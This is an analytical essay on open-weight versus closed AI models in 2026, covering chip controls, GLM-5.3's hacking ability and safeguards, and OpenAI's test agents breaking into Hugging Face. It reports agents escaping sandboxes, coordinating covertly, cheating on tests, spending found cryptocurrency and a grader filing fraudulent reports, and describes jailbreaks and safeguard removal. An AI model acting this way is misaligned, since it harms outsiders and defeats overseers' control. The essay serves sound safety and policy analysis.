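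Anthropic would profit from much of this. It makes its money from closed models, K3 undercut its prices, and limits on chips and distillation would slow its cheapest competitors. Its hidden restrictions on AI research also make it harder to accept Amodei's assurance that protection from competition "has never been my goal". But he opposed a ban on Chinese models, the measure that would have protected Anthropic most directly. And well before K3 threatened Anthropic's sales, he had said that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. His commercial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence on chips and distillation, and the events of November provided some.

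### Who has power over an open model

Nobody has reliable market shares for open-weight models. Anthropic can count its customers, but Moonshot can't know who runs K3, and Moonshot's annual recurring revenue of more than $200 million covers only people who pay the company. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American businesses use Chinese open models widely but that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product.

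*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that people had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face by March 2026, the most for any family of models. Many of these are probably little used, so the count is only a rough guide, but it suggests that open AI can be concentrated too, with thousands of developers building on one company's weights.

What those developers gain in independence depends on how they run the model.

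| How a customer uses the model | Who could cut off the current version | Who decides whether to publish the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, from Anthropic or a cloud company | Anthropic or the US government | Anthropic |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot's own service | Moonshot or the Chinese government | Moonshot |
| Kimi K3, on a rented American server | The cloud company or the US government | Moonshot |
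| Kimi K3, on the customer's own machines | Nobody remotely, though a law could forbid its use | Moonshot |

Few customers can afford to buy the machines they would need to be fully independent. Running K3 well takes Nvidia racks that cost $4 million to $6 million each, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, $4 million buys about 267 billion tokens, so only a very heavy user would save money by buying a rack, even before paying for electricity and staff. Everyone else has to rent, which gives cloud companies and Nvidia power, as Widder and colleagues predicted of open AI in general.

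Renting K3 is still safer for the customer than renting Fable 5. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold access to Fable 5, but when Anthropic switched it off, customers of all three lost it. A customer whose cloud company drops K3 can run the same weights at another one. Open weights therefore give each cloud company less power over any one customer, even though they make cloud companies more powerful as a group.

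The House committees were more worried about China. They described China's open models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy who said the approach combined cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They compared the models to Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

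The terms already seem to be changing. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, much as Meta's did, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Companies could keep using models they had already downloaded under earlier licences, but those models would become outdated, and a company that had built its products around Kimi or Qwen could need months to switch to another family. This gives China influence, though considerably less than the United States had over users of Fable 5 in June.

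### Chip controls instead of a ban

The US government did not ban Chinese open models in the months after K3. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October it had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation and was relying on limits on government purchases and on American companies' own defences. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which made it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

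The government then tightened its controls on chips, as Amodei had wanted. In May BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had reminded exporters that they also need licences to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in someone else's data centre, but a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large amounts of that computing power too. The next day the House committees published their report, which recommended, among other things, building an American alternative to Chinese open models and tracking which models are in use.

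The Business Times reported the first effects a week later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and people familiar with the matter said it expected that gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These forecasts come from anonymous sources, and Chinese companies have an interest in making American rules look harmful. But the forecasts support Amodei's claim that chips are the real limit on Chinese AI.

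They also show how much influence the US government has over foreign open models. It can't withdraw K3, but it may be able to decide how long K3's users wait for a successor. Those users include many of the American companies that signed the July letter.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that shutting China out only pushes it to develop its own technology. He isn't neutral either, since Nvidia would like to sell chips there, but Z.ai already has a data centre that uses only Chinese chips. On 23 November it also released GLM-5.4, which has about a quarter as many weights as GLM-5.5 will have. Z.ai says the smaller model matches models with two to three trillion weights. If that holds up in use, the new rule will hold back Chinese open models less than Moonshot fears.

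## The Hugging Face breach and defence with an open model

The supporter in 2010 said that having good software of your own helps protect you against other people's. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had to try this in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents broke into its systems. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, running programs and using websites. These agents ran on OpenAI's closed models, and Hugging Face investigated them with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Z.ai had released a month earlier. Critics of open weights usually worry about attackers using open models against defenders who use closed ones.

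### How a test reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model has to find a flaw in a program and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work to see the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and gave them no direct internet access. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them, as OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July.

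Accounts differ on whether the escape happened in training or testing. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in happened during a test, but the agents had learned the behaviour behind it in training. In May, agents in training began leaving one another messages on the software server and found a way through it to the internet. Training also rewarded some agents for cheating, which made later cheating more likely.

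The attack did not improve the agents' scores. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already found the answers by cheating in another way. Many kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the grader would also check how they got the answers, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

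The research groups METR and Redwood Research independently studied the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and most of the rest came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. Some agents took no part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "clearly unethical".

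| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another during training and reached the internet | One OpenAI team, late in the month |
| 26 June to 5 July | Took control of the software server during a hacking test | OpenAI's security staff, who let the test continue after an alert on 27 June and took the server offline on 5 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again, a day after OpenAI restarted the tests | Nobody |
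| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| 13 to 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI, on 19 July |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and took full control of at least one. They copied four private code repositories and some private test data, and collected passwords and access keys for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets that people download from its site. Altering those files could have spread the harm much further.

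Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate serious security alerts from routine ones. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data.

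OpenAI's first statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true only of the alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same attack.

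### Why Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2

Once Hugging Face knew about the intrusion, it had to work out what the agents had touched. Its log held more than 17,000 actions, and some of the activity was a decoy. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a later count of about 17,600 actions, including 7,677 on 11 July.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading closed models, through their developers' paid services. This meant sending large amounts of real attack code, which the safety filters blocked. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that such filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reported that the refusals came from a model by one of the top American AI companies.

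Improving the filter is unlikely to fix this problem easily. An attacker and a defender can ask the same question, and they differ in who they are and what they will do with the answer. A filter that checks only the text has to refuse both or help both. With the filter it had just added to Fable 5, Anthropic moved towards refusing both.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where no outside filter applied. The model helped reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from the decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The log and the credentials in it never left the company's systems.

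At the time, Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker was using an open model or had got around a closed one's safeguards. Either way, it wrote, usage policies were hindering the defenders but not the attacker. But it said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

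### What the open model contributed

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 only after the agents had spent much of a weekend inside its systems and had taken the data. Analysing a log afterwards is a more modest benefit than the supporter in 2010 had hoped for, which was that good software would help its owner anticipate attacks and prepare for them.

The benefit is still real, because a thief can use a stolen password until somebody cancels it. When OpenAI called about the credentials it had found, Hugging Face was ahead of it. GLM-5.2 probably helped, since part of its job was to list the credentials at risk. But the analysis did not identify the attacker. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, and neither company made the connection until they compared their findings.

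The supporter also thought that victims suffer because they have no comparable model to respond with. GLM-5.2 was almost certainly worse at hacking than OpenAI's research model, but this mattered little because sorting through a record of an attack is easier than devising an attack. A defender can therefore benefit considerably from an open model that is months behind the best closed ones. The stronger model would have the advantage, however, if the defender were trying to find the same unknown flaws before the attacker does.

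A closed model might have done the job as well or better if its developer had approved Hugging Face in advance. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved security teams more help from its models, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to it after the breach. Anthropic runs a similar scheme, Project Glasswing, for selected organisations. Attackers and defenders can make similar requests, and vetting helps developers tell them apart by checking who is asking.

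But vetted access would have meant sending stolen credentials to an outside company. If that company had been OpenAI, Hugging Face would have been giving its evidence to the owner of the agents that had attacked it. The developer or its government can also withdraw access, as happened to users of Mythos 5 in June, whereas nobody could have taken GLM-5.2 away from Hugging Face during the investigation.

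Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it employs AI specialists and owns suitable computers. Under its announcement, a reader asked whether smaller organisations without expensive servers were exposed, and another replied that GLM-5.2 would run well enough on four of Nvidia's small desktop machines. If so, many medium-sized companies could afford this kind of defence, though they would still need somebody who knows how to use it. A dentist's office or a village school will have to rely on an outside company with that expertise.

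### OpenAI's other incidents

In this case, a model harmed an outsider even though it was unreleased and its weights were closed. Critics of open weights cite this kind of third-party harm as a reason to keep dangerous models closed.

OpenAI has since published more cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that its disclosure page listed 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model being tested paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found online, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". That happened on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September.

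By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was searching about 50 petabytes of records for more, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach was still the worst case it had found. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic has admitted its models also escaped a test environment.

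These incidents show that a model can hurt outsiders even when its developer keeps the weights private. They don't prove that closed models do more harm than open ones. OpenAI can list incidents because it keeps records of what its models do, and nobody keeps such records for the thousands of people who run Kimi or Qwen on their own machines. Publishing the research model's weights would not have prevented the breach, and would have given the same abilities to anyone who wanted them.

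The incidents also show how much outsiders depend on what a closed developer chooses to tell them. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in tests. Fortune (2026) reported that employees had felt pressure from executives to keep quiet about it. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. After the July breach, Hugging Face published a detailed account sooner than OpenAI, the company responsible. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's short update that week. OpenAI's full report followed a month later.

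Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the breach proved that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. Delangue's business depends on open models, and open weights had little to do with how the breach began, but the point about secrecy is fair. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and the internet, but the managers who handled the July incident did not understand what this meant. Outside researchers might have understood it if OpenAI had told them.

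### Whether a closed developer can correct its mistakes

Supporters of closed models can reply that OpenAI was at least able to shut its models down. It began stopping the tests within hours of tracing the alert on 19 July. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, although on 29 July it found one more version running. It then encrypted the research model's weights and restricted access to them. If OpenAI had published those weights in June, copies would still be running on other people's computers.

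OpenAI could also study what had gone wrong by going back through its training records, which a downloaded model's weights don't contain. It found where training had rewarded cheating. For example, one agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. METR and Redwood could examine about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts because OpenAI had kept them, though their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its own investigation from their review.

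OpenAI then began rewarding its models for stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible. It now also monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and tests that involve tools. It says this monitoring would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In August it was holding back its largest planned training run.

This is the best argument for closed weights in the episode, but OpenAI missed earlier chances to stop the agents. It could have stopped them in May, when one of its teams first saw them misbehave; on 27 June, when staff decided that the test could go on; and on 7 July, when they restarted the tests after repairing the server. The power to withdraw a model protects outsiders only when the developer knows that something is wrong and takes it seriously. The corrections are also unfinished. On 6 October, a model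 that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports on what it had found.

OpenAI's figures suggest another reason to worry about released weights. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was running its models without those protections during the breach, and anyone who downloads a model can choose to do the same. Even with a sandbox and a security team, OpenAI lost control for almost two weeks. A hobbyist who gave a similarly capable model a difficult task and an internet connection would have no sandbox or security team.

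Hugging Face eventually learned that the agents that attacked it belonged to OpenAI, a large company that could repair the damage and be held responsible for it. Delangue said OpenAI had no malicious intent, while The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the breach would raise questions about liability. By contrast, someone attacked by an anonymous person's copy of an open model may have no one to seek compensation from.

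### The Open Secure AI Alliance

More than 30 companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, three days after the open letter in support of open weights (Kelley, 2026, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*). Nvidia led it, and Microsoft, IBM and Dell joined. OpenAI and Anthropic did not join (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*). The alliance is now a project of the Linux Foundation.

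The alliance aims to give defenders a shared set of open models, tools and techniques that they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. Members are meant to test systems together and turn what they find into protections that everyone can use. *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026) describes a first set of guidelines and some open tools for securing agents, which the alliance presented at the Black Hat security conference in early August.

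The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* mainly argues that open source succeeded because people could observe it, and that AI security needs the same quality. Hugging Face's experience supports the alliance's programme for a different reason. Its staff needed a model that would accept the attack log and keep it on the company's own systems, but they didn't need to look inside GLM-5.2. Being able to inspect the model would matter more if it had a hidden fault like the one CrowdStrike found in R1.

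Nvidia would gain if every company ran its own defensive models, but the plan may still be good. Smaller organisations can't build these defences alone, and tools that work with any model would keep working after a change of supplier or a sudden order from the US government.

Some of the alliance's work is safer to publish than the rest. A better sandbox, or a program that monitors agents for suspicious behaviour, helps defenders a lot and attackers very little. A model that can find unknown flaws in software helps both, and the alliance also wants its shared defences to include capable open models.

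## GLM-5.3 and the release of a model that can build cyberattacks

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August 2026. The model succeeds GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to work out what intruders had done, and it can do much of an intruder's work itself. No earlier open-weight model had been as good at attacking other people's computers, so the release tests the third-party harm objection more directly than Kimi K3's did.

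### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could work with the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

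Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Post-training is the further training a developer gives a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Z.ai had the model practise software tasks, including finding security flaws, and rewarded it for succeeding. The model's ability to turn those flaws into attacks then grew more than Z.ai had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

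GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another company with enough compute and suitable practice tasks could have started from the same model. Perplexity had shown that people who fork a model can remove an unwanted behavior, and Z.ai's two months of work suggest that they could also add a dangerous skill.

Z.ai presented the release as a way to help defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It said its models had already found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. Reports differ on how serious the flaws were. Axios described more than 1,000 as critical or high in severity, while SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) described 1,097 as medium to high.

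### Anthropic's longer head start for defenders

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in the spring. On 7 April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a new closed model that was unusually good at computer security. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first.

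*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn individual flaws into working parts of an attack and then combine those parts into a complete one. Far fewer people can do that than can find a bug. By September, the participants in Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws.

These defenders had about 20 weeks with Mythos Preview before anyone could download GLM-5.3, while Z.ai's partners had two weeks. Two weeks is enough to test a model's safeguards but very little time to repair software. Somebody has to confirm each reported flaw, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else, and then users have to install it. A tired volunteer maintaining a project alone, as xz's maintainer was, might not even read the report in two weeks.

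Glasswing spreads power less evenly, though. Anthropic chooses who gets the model, so it strongly influences whose software becomes safer first. The maintainer of a small program without access has to hope a participant will examine it. After Z.ai's release, that maintainer could rent a server and check the code without anyone's permission. Even approved defenders can lose access, as users of Mythos 5 did in June.

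Z.ai could have combined the two approaches by keeping the weights private for several months, letting many more maintainers use the model through its own service, and publishing the weights once the maintainers had repaired the worst flaws. It would have lost customers who want to run a model themselves, and perhaps its lead over Moonshot.

### How capable GLM-5.3 is

An exploit is a program or set of commands that uses a flaw to make a computer do something its owner doesn't want. GLM-5.3 is much better at finding flaws than at building exploits or breaking into whole networks.

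| Who ran the test | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Find and confirm known flaws (CyberGym, 1,507 tasks) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8%; GLM-5.2: 77.2% |
| Z.ai | Progress towards full exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench, 41 tasks) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0%; GLM-5.2: 24.4% |
| Z.ai | Exploits built within six hours (ExploitGym, 869 tasks) | 130 | Mythos 5: 247; GLM-5.2: 39 |
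| Anthropic | Working browser exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Irregular | Attacks with several stages, completed at least once | 3 of 13 | Irregular's best result for an open model |

Z.ai bases its claim to lead the world at finding flaws on the CyberGym benchmark. GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 there by 0.7 points, or about ten tasks, in a single run, which could easily be luck. The model card lists the Anthropic scores under Fable 5, while Baptista and Chen list the same scores under Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

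The gap is much larger on ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. GLM-5.3 built about half as many exploits as Mythos 5 in six hours. It built nearly twice as many as Kimi K3, but Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's normal speed and counted K3 as running at about a third of GLM-5.3's speed. Some of GLM-5.3's lead over K3 therefore comes from speed rather than skill, though the difference may not matter to an attacker in a hurry.

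ExploitBench gives partial credit for each step towards a full exploit, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% doesn't mean that it broke into the software in half of the tasks. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the same benchmark on K3. Across the 41 tasks, K3 scored 32% without once reaching the last step, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that step in 20 tasks on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

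Anthropic's count of working exploits is therefore more useful. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported on 29 September that GLM-5.3 had produced working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily explain a difference of six. On this task, an open model had roughly matched the one Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release in April.

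Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a competitor's open model look alarming, but other testers found broadly the same thing. On 17 September CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was a record for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed ones. In separate tests, Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which should worry defenders who plan to run it on their own systems.

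### How far open models trail closed ones

K3 was far behind in July, but five weeks later GLM-5.3 had caught up with an April model on at least one important task. One release is a poor guide to the usual gap, so AISI measured the gap across several releases.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how many months passed between the release of a closed model and that of an open model that did about equally well. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need more than ten years' security experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

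AISI also ran a longer test called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 computers. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

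Together, these results give a lag of 4 to 7 months. CAISI (2026) separately judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which supports the lower end of this estimate. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would match the large jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. If Anthropic's comparison is right, GLM-5.3, an open model, matched Mythos Preview's browser exploits in less than five months, which comes close to settling the question.

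Defenders can use a lag in months to estimate how long they have to prepare, but not how much danger to expect. A model five months behind is nearly as good as the best when closed models are improving slowly, but after a jump like April's it may be unable to do something the best models do routinely, as K3's result of 0 out of 41 showed.

The lag also doesn't reflect price. One run through "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro performed much worse, but an attacker who can choose among thousands of poorly defended companies may prefer 70 attempts with V4-Pro to one with Opus for about the same total price. Such targets are already within reach of open models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, though the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

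### Safeguards once the weights are out

Z.ai said it screened risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model runs it without Z.ai's screening or monitoring.

GLM-5.3's refusals also often failed. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai could have trained the model to refuse more firmly, and perhaps should have. But CAISI points out that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist cleverly worded prompts.

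The same freedom that let Perplexity remove R1's censorship lets others remove GLM-5.3's safeguards. A licence could allow the first change and forbid the second, but a criminal would ignore it.

Z.ai can't undo the release. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, plus 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned versions that other people made. Many of those downloads are repeats, and few people own computers that can run a model with 753 billion weights, but one surviving copy would be enough to spread it again. Attackers can keep a copy for crime, and defenders can keep one for emergencies. AISI also lists this permanence among the benefits of open weights, since users get a model that no provider can change or retire.

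If safeguards added at the end of training are so easy to remove, a developer could instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data and training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, as an attacker might, on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models resisted relearning it more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added later, with no measurable loss of other abilities.

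Filtering has limits even in biology. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, so an attacker who has the right documents can use a model to help understand those documents. The models were also about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, and a larger model may be able to work out more of what its developer removed.

Filtering training data looks much less promising for hacking than for biology. Dangerous biology is partly a body of specialised facts, and a developer can remove many of them without making the model worse at other things. Writing an exploit is mostly ordinary programming, applied to a flaw in someone else's software. Understanding memory, browsers and operating systems well enough to repair them gives a model most of what it needs to attack them. GLM-5.3 also acquired its skill through practice after its main training, which filtering the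 original texts would not have prevented.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out what attackers could do with the weights by fine-tuning the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained it on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and on security challenges. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than the open models people could already download, and it did not substantially advance on them. OpenAI took this as a reason to release the model.

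This is the right kind of test for an open model because it assumes that people will remove the safeguards. It would be a sensible part of the mandatory testing that Amodei proposed. But GLM-5.3 shows how it can go wrong. If Z.ai had tested GLM-5.2 this way before publishing it in June, its testers would have had to anticipate two months of post-training that more than doubled the model's exploit scores. A worst-case test covers only what the testers can do with their current methods and budget, and the weights will still be available when someone has better methods or a bigger budget.

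Comparing a new model with existing open models also has a weakness. Ten releases in a row may each pass because each adds only a little to what is already public, even though a single release that added as much as all ten might have been rejected. GLM-5.3 would not have passed on the grounds that it added little. It scored 22 points higher than K3 on ExploitBench, so it clearly gave attackers something they couldn't download before.

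AISI thinks that no current method guarantees an open-weight model is safe, but that several could reduce the risk, especially together. Delaying the release of the weights should be one of them, because it is the only one that an attacker can't undo by fine-tuning, although it works only until the delay ends.

### Patches, vaccines and who benefits from wide access

Any copy of GLM-5.3 will help whoever runs it, so much depends on what attackers and defenders can each do with the flaws it finds. The developer of a new program can have a model search the code before releasing it, when attackers can't yet target it. A flaw fixed at this stage never reaches users. In this situation wide access favours defenders, because more developers can check their code with a good model.

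Software already in use is harder to protect. Anderson's symmetry between attackers and defenders can fail here because attackers can study a published fix during the patch gap, the time before users install it.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested how well GLM-5.3 could use the patch gap. Firefox is open source, so its developer, Mozilla, publishes fixes to the code before the updated browser reaches users. The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack.

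It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. If a user merely visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) had predicted in April that attacks on known but unrepaired flaws would increase. These results show how cheap such attacks could become.

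Ament and colleagues don't show that any beginner could do the same. They spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic place to test the attacks. To attack the most recent versions, the model needed a separate, unpublished flaw in addition to the published repairs. Mozilla repaired that flaw on 27 October after the team reported it. The team spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome but failed to break into it. They also make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

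They advise software developers to deliver repairs faster and to keep each one private until it is ready for users. The second suggestion is awkward for supporters of open source, because an open model that can read a repair and attack the flaw it fixes gives open-source projects a reason to do part of their work in secret, if only for a few days. Closed software offers limited protection, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can learn from repairs to Windows without the source code.

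Firefox is also a favourable case for defenders. Mozilla has paid staff and now issues weekly updates, which most browsers install automatically. But a hospital scanner or factory controller may run the same software for 15 years because an update could disrupt it or because the manufacturer has gone out of business. Finding more flaws in such a machine helps only attackers, at least until somebody replaces it or disconnects it from the internet.

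Open models might be more dangerous in biology than in computing because vaccines take longer to develop and distribute than software patches. Both protect against a particular threat and work only for those who get them. But a company can write a patch in days, copy it for almost nothing and send it to 200 million people in a week. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and even with an exceptionally fast effort, the first people outside trials didn't receive a fully tested vaccine until that December. Making and delivering enough doses for the world took much longer, and many people refused them.

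Publishing a patch can make unpatched computers easier to attack, whereas publishing a vaccine's design doesn't make unvaccinated people easier to infect. Most patches also protect only the machines that install them, while a vaccine can protect unvaccinated people by slowing the spread of a disease. But these two disadvantages matter less than the speed of a patch. It is bad if attackers can read files from some people's browsers for a week, but a new disease that spreads for a year without a vaccine could kill millions.

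The case for publishing a capable model is therefore much stronger when its dangerous skill is hacking than when it is designing pathogens. Filtering training data, the most durable safeguard so far, also seems to work best in biology. A developer could leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data and publish a strong programming model, and its users would lose very little.

### Warnings and the record up to December

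Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, about the previous model, had already argued that cybercrime involves many jobs, such as breaking in, staying hidden and moving through a victim's network, and that no single one of them holds criminals back. Criminals could run an open model on their own machines to help with all of these jobs. Mythos may be better at hacking, but its developer can see what users ask it to do.

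Lawfare starts from similar premises but concludes instead that governments should concentrate on protecting computer systems. It expects everyone to eventually have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". This is probably right about the long run, but it undervalues delay. Protecting computer systems takes time, and the participants in Glasswing used the time they had to find 10,000 flaws.

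In October 2026 Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, responded to the warnings by saying that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. That still appears to be true in early December, about 14 weeks after the weights came out. Attackers do use open AI tools. In August the security company Dream reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but that attack happened before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

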